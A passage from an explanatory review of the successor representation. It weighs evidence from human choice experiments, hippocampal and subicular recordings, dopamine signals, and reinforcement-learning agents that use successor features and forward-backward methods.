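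The fast responses in 2026 could also have a simpler explanation. Most people repeated their practised path after a transition change, while most switched after the other changes. Repeating a practised choice may be quicker than making a new one, whatever kind of learning produced the choice. Researchers could check this by comparing response times only on trials where people made the same choice in each condition.

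### Cash in an apartment, drinks in a bar

High-risk drinkers did not show a larger gap between reward and transition revaluation than low-risk drinkers, in either the apartment or the bar setting. The gap was clearly larger in the apartment, where the odds of switching after a reward change were 73 times those after a transition change, compared with 8.6 times in the bar. In the mixed model that fitted best, the weight on the successor representation was 0.69 in the apartment and 0.63 in the bar, with the rest on model-free values. The main results were similar when people rated how much each first door would earn them instead of choosing a path.

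Musial and colleagues found less use of an SR in the bar, although they had expected more. Alcohol impairs spatial learning and memory, so they suggest that people who drink may have learned that their mental maps are unreliable around alcohol and rely on stored values instead. Lower motivation seems an unlikely explanation, because people learned the original paths equally well in both settings and made no more random switches in the bar. But one group collected cash and the other collected drinks, so the type of reward may also have mattered. The researchers recommend using other comparison settings to find out which features are responsible.

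Whatever the cause, people showed different amounts of flexibility in the same task when only the story and the reward differed. One experiment is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much people in general rely on state predictions. How much they appear to use a successor representation depends on the distance to the reward, the environment and perhaps how they first explored it.

### How could anyone learn the table so quickly?

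The random-policy account works only if people form long-range predictions after taking each path once. The usual TD rule for learning an SR is too slow for this. On the path A1→B1→C1, it took three passes for the SR to predict any visits to C1 from A1, even with the highest possible learning rate.

Musial and colleagues suggest several ways people could solve the problem. They might plan at first with a one-step model, then convert it into an SR, which takes less computation to use. They might replay the forced trials in their heads. Or they might learn with an eligibility trace, a fading record of recently visited states that lets one experience update the predictions for all of them. With a full-strength trace, a single pass along A1→B1→C1 is enough to give A1 its correct entry of 0.81 for C1.

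Kahn, Bassett and Daw study the learning rule in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*. They note that researchers have often assumed that people learn an SR with the simple TD rule, but have seldom tested it against eligibility traces. In their tasks, people respond to a long sequence of items generated from a network of links. If people respond faster to items they expect, each reaction time gives some information about their predictions at that moment. The simple rule and a trace can eventually produce the same table, so the useful evidence is how the predictions change during learning. A revaluation test can't provide this, because it measures choices only after learning is over.

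### Recalling episodes instead

Giallanza and colleagues built a network that retrieves memories of past events instead of storing an SR. In the picture experiment, it too adjusts more after reward changes than after transition changes. Each memory holds a picture, its reward and a context in which the latest pictures count most. The context records the states the network has already visited, unlike a row of an SR, which predicts the states an agent will visit.

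To estimate the value of a starting picture, the network simulates what follows it. It retrieves the memory that best matches the current picture and context, adds the reward stored in it to a running total, updates the context and retrieves again. This is close to planning, except that the network searches past events instead of a transition model and never overwrites an old memory with a new one.

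Suppose the network learned A1→B1→C1 and then, during relearning, was trained on B1→C2. When it later simulates a sequence from A1 and reaches B1, its context contains traces of both A1 and B1. Its old memory of C1 also contains both traces, but its newer memory of C2 has a trace of B1 and not of A1, because relearning started at B1. The old memory is therefore a slightly better match, and the network sometimes recalls the wrong ending. After a reward change, the pictures keep the same order and the context leads to the right ending. The network can still recall an outdated reward for that ending, so its adjustment is incomplete in this case too.

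In 58 simulated runs, the network's average score was 0.52 after reward changes, the same as people's. After transition changes it was 0.34, compared with 0.45 for people, so the model exaggerates the difference it was meant to explain. Still, the model shows that the difference could come from errors in recalling individual steps, and not only from an outdated table of long-run predictions. In either case the learner predicts states, but the network does so when it has to decide.

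Giallanza and colleagues simulated only reward and transition changes. Policy revaluation would be a useful next test because people did badly at it in the castle task but well in the ten-room task, and a model based on recall should explain the difference.

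## What do animal behaviour and brain recordings add?

Brain recordings may reflect an animal's stored knowledge more directly than its choices do. If an animal uses an SR, some of its brain activity should depend on upcoming states as well as its current location. That activity should also have the SR's particular form, including its dependence on the animal's policy, and the animal should use it to choose. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others. In many recordings, rodents only move around a box, so there is little choice to explain.

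### A place cell as a column of the table

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire mainly when an animal is in one location, called the cell's place field. On the traditional view, a place cell signals that the animal is there now. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that the cell's firing rate is instead proportional to the discounted occupancy of its place field, starting from the animal's current location. The activity of all the cells at one moment would then be a row of the SR, and the activity of one cell across all locations would be a column.

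In an open room, the two views are hard to tell apart. A rat that wanders at random reaches nearby spots sooner than distant ones, so a column of its SR is a round hump that fades with distance. A cell that signalled only the rat's present position, with slight imprecision, would show much the same firing pattern.

Experiments have found that place fields become distorted around barriers. This counts against a code based on straight-line distance, because two spots on either side of a wall are close in a straight line but far apart on foot. But Stachenfeld and colleagues also simulated a code based on distance along paths that avoid obstacles, and its fields conformed to barriers as well as the SR's did.

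The direction of travel is more informative. Suppose a rat always runs from left to right along a track with five places, and a cell's location is the third. With γ at 0.9, the cell would fire as follows under an SR and under a code that loses a tenth of its strength with each step of distance.

| Code | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path distance | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
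| SR | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The SR's entries drop to 0 after the third place because the rat will not return there on this run, so the field stretches back towards the start of the track. Real place fields skew in this direction when animals repeatedly run the same way, and neither distance code can explain it. Drugs that block NMDA receptors, which many forms of synaptic learning require, disrupt the lasting backward growth of the fields, which fits a prediction learned from experience.

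The skew is good evidence that place cells reflect what usually comes next, but weaker evidence for the SR in particular. Stachenfeld and colleagues matched only the general pattern of skewing, and any code in which cells come to fire early would produce a similar skew.

Stachenfeld and colleagues also used the SR to explain an experiment in which rats swam round a ring-shaped tank to a hidden platform. The segment with the platform contained the most place fields, and the segment before it had the second most. In the simulation, the rat swims in one direction and lingers at the platform. Other places therefore predict the platform strongly, and fields spread into the segment before it. The SR also implies larger fields near the platform, but the real ones were about the same size as elsewhere. They accept that the SR is "still an incomplete account" of how reward affects place fields.

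In their theory, reward affects the map only through the policy. A new reward should therefore change place fields only as the animal changes its habits and travels the new routes. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki (2026), in *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs*, suggest a more direct influence. They note that place fields crowd around rewards and objects, whereas earlier SR models of the hippocampus fix the fields' locations in advance. In their simulation of a one-dimensional track, the hippocampus receives input from 600 cells that respond just before or after a reward and 600 cells that carry purely spatial signals. The hippocampal layer forms place fields from these inputs, and a second layer learns successor features of them. The model reproduces the crowding near rewards. If the brain worked this way, reward would help determine which features the animal predicts, as it does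 when a designer trains features to fit reward.

Some of the evidence comes from people and doesn't involve physical space. In one imaging study that Stachenfeld and colleagues discuss, people watched abstract pictures whose order followed random walks on a network with several clusters. Hippocampal activity patterns were more similar for pictures from the same cluster, as an SR would imply. However, pictures in the same cluster are also fewer steps apart, so a path-distance code could explain at least part of this. In a virtual city with teleporters, hippocampal patterns reflected both how close two places were and how long it took to travel between them, which counts against a code based on straight-line distance alone.

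Stachenfeld and colleagues extend the theory to grid cells, neurons in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced points across a room. They propose that these cells represent the SR's eigenvectors, or basic patterns. This would explain why grids line up with the walls of a square room but vary more in a circular one, and why they differ between the two halves of a trapezoid. The fit is imperfect in a rectangular room, where the SR's patterns can have different spacings along the two walls but real grids have roughly the same spacing in all directions. The SR also shares its eigenvectors with the graph Laplacian, a standard table of which places connect to which, so grid cells could reflect the layout of the room without predicting anything.

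### A door that no longer opens

A new barrier changes where an animal can go next, but also what it sees and touches and how it moves. De Cothi and Barry (2020), in *Neurobiological successor features for spatial navigation*, built a model whose basic features are boundary vector cells, which respond to a wall at a particular distance and in a particular direction. The successor features of these cells describe place cells well after experimenters insert a barrier. But in such a model the barrier changes the inputs as well as the predictions, so we can't tell from the fit how much the predictions contribute.

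In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) changed where rats could go without moving the walls. Their maze had four identical boxes in a square, joined by swing doors that the experimenters could lock. Locked and unlocked doors looked and felt the same until a rat pushed them. A bell signalled which box would have food, and the rat searched that box for scattered cereal until the next bell.

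Each recording day had two sessions with all doors unlocked, then two with changed doors, and a final one with all doors unlocked. On some days the experimenters locked one door in both directions, and on others they made all four doors one-way. Within the first quarter of the first changed session, the five rats were already pushing less on the locked sides.

The rats' place cells showed no matching change. On the days with one fully locked door, only 13 of 261 place cells changed in a way that followed the state of the door. This was no more than the number that changed between the first two sessions, when all the doors stayed unlocked. Among cells with a field near the locked door, 3 of 56 followed its state. The fields also kept their size and firing rate. The rats knew which doors were locked, so their brains must have stored this somewhere, but it did not appear in the firing of these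 cells, which were in the CA1 region of the hippocampus.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the predictive map, because Duvelle and colleagues expected an SR to change near a blocked route. But the size of the expected change depends on the rats' behaviour. To keep the data comparable, the main analyses covered only periods when rats were searching for food inside a box. Suppose a searching rat beside an open door goes through it on one step in twenty. With γ at 0.9, the chance of crossing on the next step adds only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the discounted occupancy of the spot behind the door. On a route the rat always takes, it would add 0.9. Locking a rarely used door might therefore change the SR too little to detect.

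Duvelle and colleagues also suggest that SR-like patterns may appear when animals repeat the same behaviour more consistently. They list other places where the brain could store the state of the doors, including the hippocampal area CA3, the subiculum and the prefrontal cortex. CA1 itself could also store it, in how cells fire together or in what they replay. Still, the experiment weakens the case that earlier studies with barriers seemed to make, because the effect was absent when experimenters left the walls alone and compared similar behaviour.

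### How neurons could learn the table

The SR is a good theory of the hippocampus only if neurons can learn it. In *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays*, Bono, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show that a known kind of change at synapses is enough in principle. In their model, place cells in CA3 connect to place cells in CA1. A connection strengthens when the CA3 cell fires shortly before the CA1 cell, and weakens somewhat whenever the CA3 cell fires. They prove that the connection strengths settle at the entries of the SR.

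The model works like TD learning with an eligibility trace whose strength depends on how fast activity moves from state to state. When the animal walks at normal speed, there is almost no trace, so a prediction spreads back about one state per run. During replay, the same sequence runs much faster and the trace is almost at full strength. A single replay could therefore produce the quick long-range learning that the random-policy account of the ten-room task requires. However, Bono and colleagues simulated neurons and did not test this idea on people.

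Different learning rules lead to different predictions. Keck, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations*, consider a rule that strengthens a connection when two cells fire close together in time, whichever fires first. There is some evidence for such a rule in CA3. The cells then learn an SR for a mixture of the real transitions and the same transitions run backwards:

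P_mixed = ½(P_forward + P_backward).

For a rat that always runs clockwise round a loop, the mixture gives each neighbouring place a probability of one half. The resulting SR is the same as for a rat that always runs anticlockwise, so the fields don't skew. When Keck and colleagues used this rule for CA3 and an order-sensitive one for CA1, the simulated CA3 fields shifted less than the CA1 fields, as experimenters have found in animals.

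In spaces where an animal can go back the way it came, simulated agents with the mixed table were better at finding a new goal without relearning their predictions. Where that wasn't possible, agents with the ordinary SR did better. But the mixed table makes the theory harder to test. Skewed fields support an SR learned by an order-sensitive rule, but a lack of skew doesn't rule out the SR, because such fields can still fit one learned by the other rule. Researchers would then need another way to tell the SR from a path-distance code in recordings.

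### Longer predictions in the subiculum

In *Subicular spatial codes arise from predictive mapping*, Bennett, de Cothi and colleagues (2026) looked for the SR in the subiculum, the main output of the hippocampus. Some subicular cells fire along walls, and others fire in several corners of a box. Bennett and colleagues suggest that both patterns come from how rats and mice move. The animals tend to run along walls and stop in corners, so an animal in one corner is likely to be in the next one soon.

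To test this, they simulated 400 place cells and used TD learning to find their successor features along paths that real rodents had taken. They applied the same criteria to the model and to recorded neurons. For example, they counted a cell as a boundary cell if its activity had a correlation above 0.7 with the best-fitting boundary vector cell.

| Cells | Boundary cells | Corner cells in a square box |
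|---|---|---|
| Recorded in the subiculum | 41.1% | 7% |
| Successor features | 35.6% | 5% |
| Simulated place cells | 23.9% | 0% |
| Successor features of successor features | 72% | 18% |

(The article gives 13.9 per cent for boundary cells among the simulated place cells, but its count of 287 out of 1,200 comes to 23.9.)

The plain successor features come close to the recorded proportions. The last row is for a two-stage version in which CA1 first makes short predictions and the subiculum then makes longer ones from them. Bennett and colleagues take its high percentages as a sign that boundary and corner cells emerge robustly from such a hierarchy. But these cells are much less common in the brain than in the two-stage model, so it fits the recorded proportions worse than the plain successor features do.

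The study also compared whole populations of cells by dividing each box into nine parts and measuring how similar the activity was from one part to another. For subiculum recordings from nine rats and five mice, the successor features had a correlation of 0.89 with the data, against 0.79 for the simulated place cells. Successor features trained on random paths, with no preference for walls, scored 0.85. The difference between 0.89 and 0.85 is small but statistically reliable, and it bears directly on the SR's form because the two versions differ only in the policy that generated their training paths.

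For CA1 recordings from eight rats, the corresponding scores were 0.85, 0.81 and 0.87, with no reliable differences. Successor features thus did no better than ordinary place cells in the region where the predictive-map theory began. This is not very surprising, since Bennett and colleagues designed the simulated place cells to resemble those in CA1. They also note earlier work in which successor features fitted CA1 better when the model built them from boundary signals.

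The best discount factor also differed between the regions, at about 0.995 for the subiculum and 0.9 for CA1. At 10 to 12 steps per second, the subiculum's horizon is about 200 steps, or close to 20 seconds, while CA1's is only about one second. If CA1's horizon is that short, a locked door should affect only cells with fields very close to it, but Duvelle and colleagues found no change even within 25 centimetres of the doors.

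Long firing fields beside walls do not prove that cells predict where the animal will go. Rodents run along walls in both directions, so an average of the animal's locations over the past 20 seconds would also stretch along the wall. The skew of the field distinguishes the two explanations, because a cell that reflects upcoming visits starts to fire before the animal arrives, while one that reflects recent visits keeps firing after it has left.

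Bennett and colleagues measured this in 147 subiculum cells with fields near walls. When the main direction of running changed between two sessions, the fields tended to shift the opposite way, as the SR implies. The correlation was −0.22, so the direction of running explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in the shifts. In 105 CA1 cells the correlation was −0.11, which was not reliable. The difference between the two correlations could easily be due to chance (z of about 0.9), so these data don't show that the subiculum is more predictive than CA1 on this measure.

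The subiculum is a better candidate than CA1 for an SR-like code, because using the animals' real paths improves the SR model's fit and the fields skew in the direction the model predicts. The recordings do not test whether the animals use that code to decide where to go.

### Are the predictions used in choice?

Latent learning comes closer to answering this. An SR and a planner account equally well for the benefit of exploring a maze before it contains food. But Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, point to older experiments in which the benefit depended on how the rats had explored.

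In one of these, by Karn and Munn, some rats explored a maze in trials that ended when they reached the place where food would later be. Others explored for the same length of time, but experimenters removed them from wherever they were. Both groups later learned the route faster than rats that had never explored, and the first group did best. A planner that had seen the whole maze should gain about as much from either kind of exploration, because the one-step transitions are the same. An SR depends on the policy, so runs that repeatedly end at the future goal will leave a stronger prediction of reaching it.

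Menezes and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated agents that learned successor features in neural networks. The agents had 50 trials without reward in a grid or a maze, then 50 with a reward at the goal. As with the rats, exploration that ended at the future goal helped most, under several ways of choosing actions.

One detail of the simulation may have increased the difference. To represent the time rats spend shut in a goal box, Menezes and colleagues made the agents replay a step from the goal to itself, except in the condition where exploration could end anywhere. With γ at 0.9, an agent that fully learned this step would predict 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 discounted visits to the goal once it got there, instead of 1. Every other state's prediction for the goal would also be ten times larger. The choice is reasonable because the rats were shut in, but it makes it harder to tell how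 much of the benefit came from the routes the agents had travelled.

The rats' results have other possible explanations too. Being taken out of the maze may have been a small reward, which would have given rats whose trials always ended at the goal a reason to go there even before the food arrived. A similar problem affects a second experiment, by Sutherland and Linggard, in which rats learned to find a hidden platform in a pool. Rats that already knew the platform's position found it fastest. Rats that had learned a wrong position were slower at first than rats with no experience of the pool, but soon became faster than them. They may have started by searching the old spot, then benefited from knowing the pool. But the platform let rats get out of the water, so they were rewarded while learning about the pool.

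Animals also learn to fear a box faster if they have explored it for a few minutes before the first shock. Stachenfeld and colleagues reproduce this with an SR, which immediately applies what the animal learns in one spot to the places that lead there. The usual explanation is that exploring lets the hippocampus combine the features of the box into a single memory, which requires no predictions. These behavioural results show that animals use what they learned about a place when there was little reward. Their behaviour also depends on how they explored, which favours an SR over a perfect planner but doesn't rule out a planner that learns some routes better than others.

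Stachenfeld and colleagues also cite experiments in which damaging the entorhinal cortex made rodents worse at navigation and disturbed the order in which hippocampal cells fired, although the animals could still recognise locations. Something in this circuit therefore matters for reaching a goal. But the damage would affect a planner's one-step transition model as well as an SR if both depended on the same region.

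The most direct approach is to measure predictions while someone is choosing. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues did this with brain imaging in people in a 2021 preprint, *Neural evidence for the successor representation in choice evaluation*, and concluded that the brain uses an SR when it evaluates choices.

If imaging shows that a person is thinking of C1 when choosing whether to start from A1, either an SR or a planner could be responsible. After transition revaluation, when B1 has started to lead to C2, a person with an outdated SR should still show activity for C1 at the moment of choice, while a planner should show activity for C2. If people also choose wrongly on the trials when activity for C1 is strongest, this would link the SR's outdated prediction to their behaviour. Showing that the activity caused the choice would still require an experiment that changed the activity and thereby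 changed the choice.

### Does dopamine carry errors about states?

If the brain learns an SR by TD learning, some neural signal must carry prediction errors about states. Dopamine is the traditional candidate for carrying errors about reward. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) reviews evidence that brief bursts of dopamine activity are "primarily driven by reward", with some effect of risk. In experiments with proper controls, punishment and merely striking events had little effect.

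In 2018 Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman argued that dopamine carries errors in predicting states as well as reward. If so, an unexpected smell or sound could produce a dopamine signal even if it was no better or worse than the one the animal expected. In the talk *Predictive Maps in the Brain*, Gershman also discusses dopamine errors as a way to learn the predictive map.

The two kinds of error are closely related, as a small example can show. Suppose a monkey gets one drop of juice on 45 per cent of trials, three drops on 45 per cent and two drops on the remaining 10 per cent. It expects two drops on average. If exactly two drops arrive, this is surprising but no better or worse than expected, so the reward error is 0. A learner that predicts each outcome as a separate state has errors for all three (leaving out discounting):

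- one drop: 0 − 0.45 = −0.45
- two drops: 1 − 0.10 = 0.90
- three drops: 0 − 0.45 = −0.45.

Multiplying each error by the number of drops and adding gives −0.45 + 1.80 − 1.35 = 0, which is the reward error. In general, as long as the reward weights are correct, the error in value is the sum of the SR's errors, each multiplied by the reward weight of its state. Dopamine activity that tracks reward errors is therefore compatible with both accounts. The dispute is about whether dopamine neurons also carry the separate errors that could produce that sum.

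An experiment of this kind with monkeys went against the broader claim. *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making* reports that the monkeys were likely to receive either one or three drops and rarely received two. The researchers found a signal for neutral surprise in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the striatum or the ventral tegmental area, where many dopamine neurons lie. So the brain registered the surprise, but apparently not through dopamine.

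However, the errors in the example also add up to 0 without any weighting, so a measurement that pooled many neurons might miss them if some neurons became more active while others became less so. Researchers would have to look at the pattern across neurons to find them. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) report such a pattern in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, with evidence from rats and people. If groups of dopamine neurons do signal what was unexpected, and not just how good it was, a reward-only account needs revising. But according to *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making*, dopamine activity in mice also seems to reflect movement speed, the position of objects and other variables, and information can be present in neurons without other parts of the brain learning from it.

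A state error need not be an SR error either, because an agent with a one-step transition model would have the same three errors when the juice arrived. After B1 starts to lead to C2, the two learners have different errors when the animal next steps from A1 to B1. The one-step learner has no error, because B1 has followed A1 as usual. The SR learner has errors of −0.81 for C1 and +0.81 for C2, because B1 now predicts C2 instead of C1. If C1 and C2 gave equal rewards, the reward error at that step would be 0. Dopamine activity that signalled the errors for C1 and C2 at that step would be much stronger evidence for the SR than a response to an unexpected smell.

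Researchers still disagree about the basic theory, the TD account of dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes the field as "ablaze with ardent debate" and says the account will probably need large improvements or may have to be abandoned.

The brain could use an SR even if dopamine signals only reward errors. Schultz describes the reward error as compatible with both model-free and model-based learning, so a brain could compute values from state predictions, use dopamine only for errors in those values, and learn the state predictions in another way. In the model by Bono and colleagues, spike timing is enough to learn an SR, without a separate signal like dopamine to carry the error.

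## What do artificial agents built on successor predictions show?

Researchers can read an artificial agent's predictions directly and test it on much harder problems than a ten-room apartment. On these problems, a neural network has to make the predictions instead of a table and generalise to states it has never encountered. An agent designed to predict future states may therefore predict them badly.

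### Choosing among stored policies

Most network versions use successor features, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017. They also described generalised policy improvement, a way to use several old policies for a new task. The agent stores successor features for each policy and multiplies them by the new task's reward weights to get a value for every action under each policy. It then takes the action with the highest value under any policy.

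Suppose a robot stands in a doorway with a fridge one step to its left and a drawer one step to its right. It has one policy for fetching milk from the fridge and another for fetching a fork from the drawer. Each policy stops once the robot has the object it went for, and the robot also picks up whatever it finds on the way. With γ at 0.9, the robot has these successor features for taking one step and then following a policy.

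| Policy after the first step | First step left | First step right |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch milk | milk 0.9, fork 0 | milk 0.73, fork 0.9 |
| Fetch fork | milk 0.9, fork 0.73 | milk 0, fork 0.9 |

In a new task, milk is worth 10 and a fork is worth 6. Following the milk policy alone, the robot would go left and earn 9. Following the fork policy alone, it would go right and earn 5.4. Going left and then following the fork policy is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.73 × 6, or about 13.4, the highest of the four values, so the robot steps left and takes the milk. At the fridge it compares values again. Only the fork policy now leads to more reward, so the robot goes to the drawer. It collects both objects, which it would not have done by following either policy alone from the doorway.

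The method can still overlook a reward. If a spoon is two steps behind the robot, the robot turns round after one step back under both policies, so every prediction for the spoon is 0 and its reward doesn't affect what the robot does. An ordinary SR fails policy revaluation for the same reason. Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* that choosing the best stored policy gives optimal behaviour for every reward only if the store contains an optimal policy for each one. The search also takes longer as the store grows.

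### Features that predict only themselves

In the kitchen example, a person chose the features. A network that sees only images has to find its own, and the obvious way of training it can fail completely. The usual TD loss for successor features is

½‖φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′) − ψ(s, a)‖²,

where φ stands for the features, ψ for the successor features and a′ for the policy's next action. Suppose the network gives every image a feature of 1 and every state a successor feature of 10. With γ at 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so the loss is zero. The network's predictions about its own features are perfect, but it can't tell one state from another.

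Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way*, prove that this collapse is possible for any γ and show it happening in a simulated two-room grid, where the successor features of different states became almost identical during training and the agent performed poorly. One remedy, which Kulkarni and colleagues used in 2016, is to make the network reconstruct its input from its features. The features then have to keep information about the input, including details that are irrelevant to the task.

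Chua and colleagues use reward instead. They train the network with two losses:

- (r − φ(s′)·w)², which adjusts only the reward weights w
- (r + γ maxₐ′ ψ(s′, a′)·w − ψ(s, a)·w)², which adjusts the features and the successor features.

Constant features can't make these losses zero if different states give different rewards. But the second loss is the ordinary loss for learning action values, with each value written as the dot product of two vectors. The network avoids collapsing to constant features because it has to predict reward.

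Chua and colleagues also offer a proof that minimising their losses minimises the usual loss for successor features, but their losses seem to require less than that. If the reward weights are 10 and 0, the value doesn't depend on the second successor feature, so the network could predict anything for it without increasing either loss.

One study tested successor features in agents that saw only images, mostly in 10 by 10 grids and a three-dimensional set of four rooms. The agents alternated between two tasks, training on each twice. The second task had a different goal location, a different layout or both. On a single task, the successor-feature agent did about as well as a standard network that stores only values. When tasks alternated, it often collected more total reward than the standard network. This is evidence that successor features can help an agent relearn, but it isn't a revaluation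 test, because the agents trained for a million steps or more on each task.

*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* also compares what the network learned with the exact SR, which is easy to calculate for a small grid. When the agent saw the whole grid, the rank correlation rose from 0.11 before training to 0.33 after. When it saw only what lay in front of it, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to about 0.33. The article describes this as correlating well, which seems generous. But the network's features need not correspond to single squares, so a modest correlation doesn't prove that its predictions are wrong.

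In another check, Chua and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the exact SR from the successor features, and it did so with little error. However, the SR has one row for each state, so a flexible second network could succeed by recognising where the agent was and supplying the right row itself.

*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that features can collapse even when a network learns to predict only its own description of the next state, rather than states further ahead, and that agents using these features then do badly on new tasks. With either kind of prediction, training needs something that keeps the features of different states distinct, such as reward, reconstruction or a penalty for making features too similar.

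### One network for many policies

Storing successor features for each policy separately becomes impractical when there are thousands of possible tasks. The forward-backward method, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021), trains one network for a whole family of policies. It builds on the successor measure, the SR's extension to continuous states. A robot has almost no chance of returning to exactly the same position, so the successor measure gives the discounted occupancy of a region, such as the metre in front of a door:

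M(X | s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ₊₁ is in X), starting with action a in state s.

The forward-backward method approximates this with two networks. The backward network gives each state s′ a short list of numbers, B(s′). The forward network gives a list of the same length, F(s, a, z), for taking action a in state s and then following policy z, where z is also a list of that length. The product F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) estimates how common s′ will be in the agent's discounted future, relative to how common it is in the training data. Training and use work as follows:

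1. Collect a large set of steps, each with a state, an action and the next state, but no reward.
2. Draw a z at random. Its policy takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz.
3. Use TD learning to move the product of F and B towards the discounted occupancy under that policy. Repeat with many other values of z.
4. After training, take a sample of states and find the reward in each. Multiply each state's B by its reward and average the results to get z.
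5. Act by choosing the action with the highest F(s, a, z)ᵀz.

The last two steps work because value is a sum of occupancies multiplied by rewards, and F is the same for every future state in that sum. F therefore factors out, leaving F multiplied by the average of B times reward.

Suppose a robot can be at a charging dock or a window, each making up half of the data. B is (1, 0) for the dock and (0, 1) for the window. After training, someone sets a reward of 6 at the dock and 0 at the window, so z is ½ × 6 × (1, 0) = (3, 0). If the robot goes to the dock and stays there, its discounted occupancy of the dock is 10 when γ is 0.9. F is then (20, 0), because multiplying F by the dock's B and by the dock's share of the data gives 20 × ½ = 10. If the robot visits the window for one step first, the occupancies are 9 for the dock and 1 for the window, and F is (18, 2). Going straight to the dock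 has a value of 20 × 3 = 60, and visiting the window first has a value of 18 × 3 = 54, so the robot goes straight to the dock.

If the reward were at the window, z would be (0, 3), and the forward network would give predictions for a different policy. This removes the main weakness of a single SR, which gives predictions for only one policy. A forward-backward agent could pass a policy revaluation test if its training covered the policy needed for the new reward.

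Such agents practise maximising a huge number of made-up reward functions, so it is slightly misleading to say that they train without reward. Each z stands for one of these functions and for the policy that should maximise it. Di Ventura and colleagues call training on arbitrary rewards "pseudo reward-free". The agent has no information about the rewards that researchers will use to test it.

### Rewards supplied after training

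An agent solves a task zero-shot if it gets the reward only after training and then acts without further learning. Di Ventura and colleagues also exclude planning and other substantial computation. Researchers call such agents behavioural foundation models, by analogy with language models that learn from a large body of text before anyone gives them a task.

The best-known example controls a simulated human body with 24 rigid parts. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained the agent in a simulator without task rewards, using a large collection of recorded human movements. They then tested it on imitating movements, reaching poses and maximising rewards. Each task is represented by a z. For a pose, z is the B of that pose, and for a movement, it is the average B of the states in the recording. They report that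 the agent was competitive with methods trained for each task and better than other unsupervised agents.

This agent learned to predict states, but it also learned values for a reward. The designers added a network that scores how closely the body's states resemble those in the human recordings, turned that score into a reward, and trained another network to store the values for it. The agent chooses actions by adding these stored values to F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Tirinzoni and colleagues explain that when the data cover the environment poorly, forward-backward agents without such guidance tend to settle on a few policies that are of little use. So the humanoid shows that successor predictions can be part of a capable agent, but part of its skill comes from stored values for moving like a person.

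Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, provide a more direct comparison with agents trained on reward. Agents had to find the best cell in a grid of 81, each with its own reward, and stay there. One group trained without the rewards, using successor features. The others practised on a set of reward functions and learned to work out a new one from experience. All agents then had six episodes to adapt, so the experiment tested fast adaptation rather than whether their first choice was correct.

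When the grid's layout stayed the same, the agents that had never seen a reward adapted to any set of rewards about equally well. Those trained on reward adapted to unfamiliar rewards only if they had practised on many different ones. This fits with the first group having learned something reusable about the grid and the second having partly learned what rewards to expect. However, the first group needed nearly all six episodes to finish adapting. The comparison also isn't entirely even, because Grigsby and colleagues had to train the reward-based agents on a fixed set of random movements, which suits them less well.

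These agents' first attempts also fall short of what they could do. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) started from four zero-shot methods and let each agent search for a better z while it acted. Performance improved by 10 to 40 per cent after a few tens of episodes. Since the search was over policies the agent already had, a better policy was available than the one the first z selected.

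An agent can score well in such experiments without predicting occupancies accurately. The robot at the dock compares 60 with 54, and it would make the same choice if errors in F changed these values to 30 and 27. A reward at one place also tests only the predictions for that place. Success on twenty rewards is good evidence that the predictions rank actions well for those twenty, and perhaps for similar ones, but the predictions could be badly wrong for regions that contain none of them.

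### Comparing predictions with the true occupancy

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, checked the predictions directly in an environment with only three states, small enough that they could calculate the correct answers. The agent can stay in the first state or move to either of the others, where it remains forever.

After 100,000 training steps, the forward-backward method's predictions had stopped improving and still had an error of about 0.04. The agent's policies were nevertheless close to optimal, diverging from the best policies by about 0.01, roughly what one would get from taking the best action 99 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues rightly count this as a failure to converge, since the problem has only three states. The result also shows that an agent can choose almost perfectly even when its predicted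 occupancies are measurably wrong.

Zheng and colleagues trace the problem to a circular dependence in the training. F predicts the future under a policy, but that policy uses F to choose its actions, so a change in either one changes the other. The standard proof that TD learning converges to the right answer doesn't cover this case, though they add that the method might still converge for some other reason.

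The one-step version avoids this circularity by predicting the future under a single fixed policy, the one that collected the data. In the same three-state environment, its error fell to 10⁻⁷ or less within 40,000 steps. The comparison favors it a little, since predicting the future under one policy is much easier than under a whole family of policies. Its predictions are accurate for an agent that keeps following the data-collecting policy, but like those of a random-policy SR, they are wrong for an agent that will choose well later.

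Zheng and colleagues then ran both versions on ten standard sets of simulated tasks, training them on recorded movements and supplying the rewards afterwards. The table gives average scores. Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a row. The last column shows the best of five other unsupervised methods.

| Tasks | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
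| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
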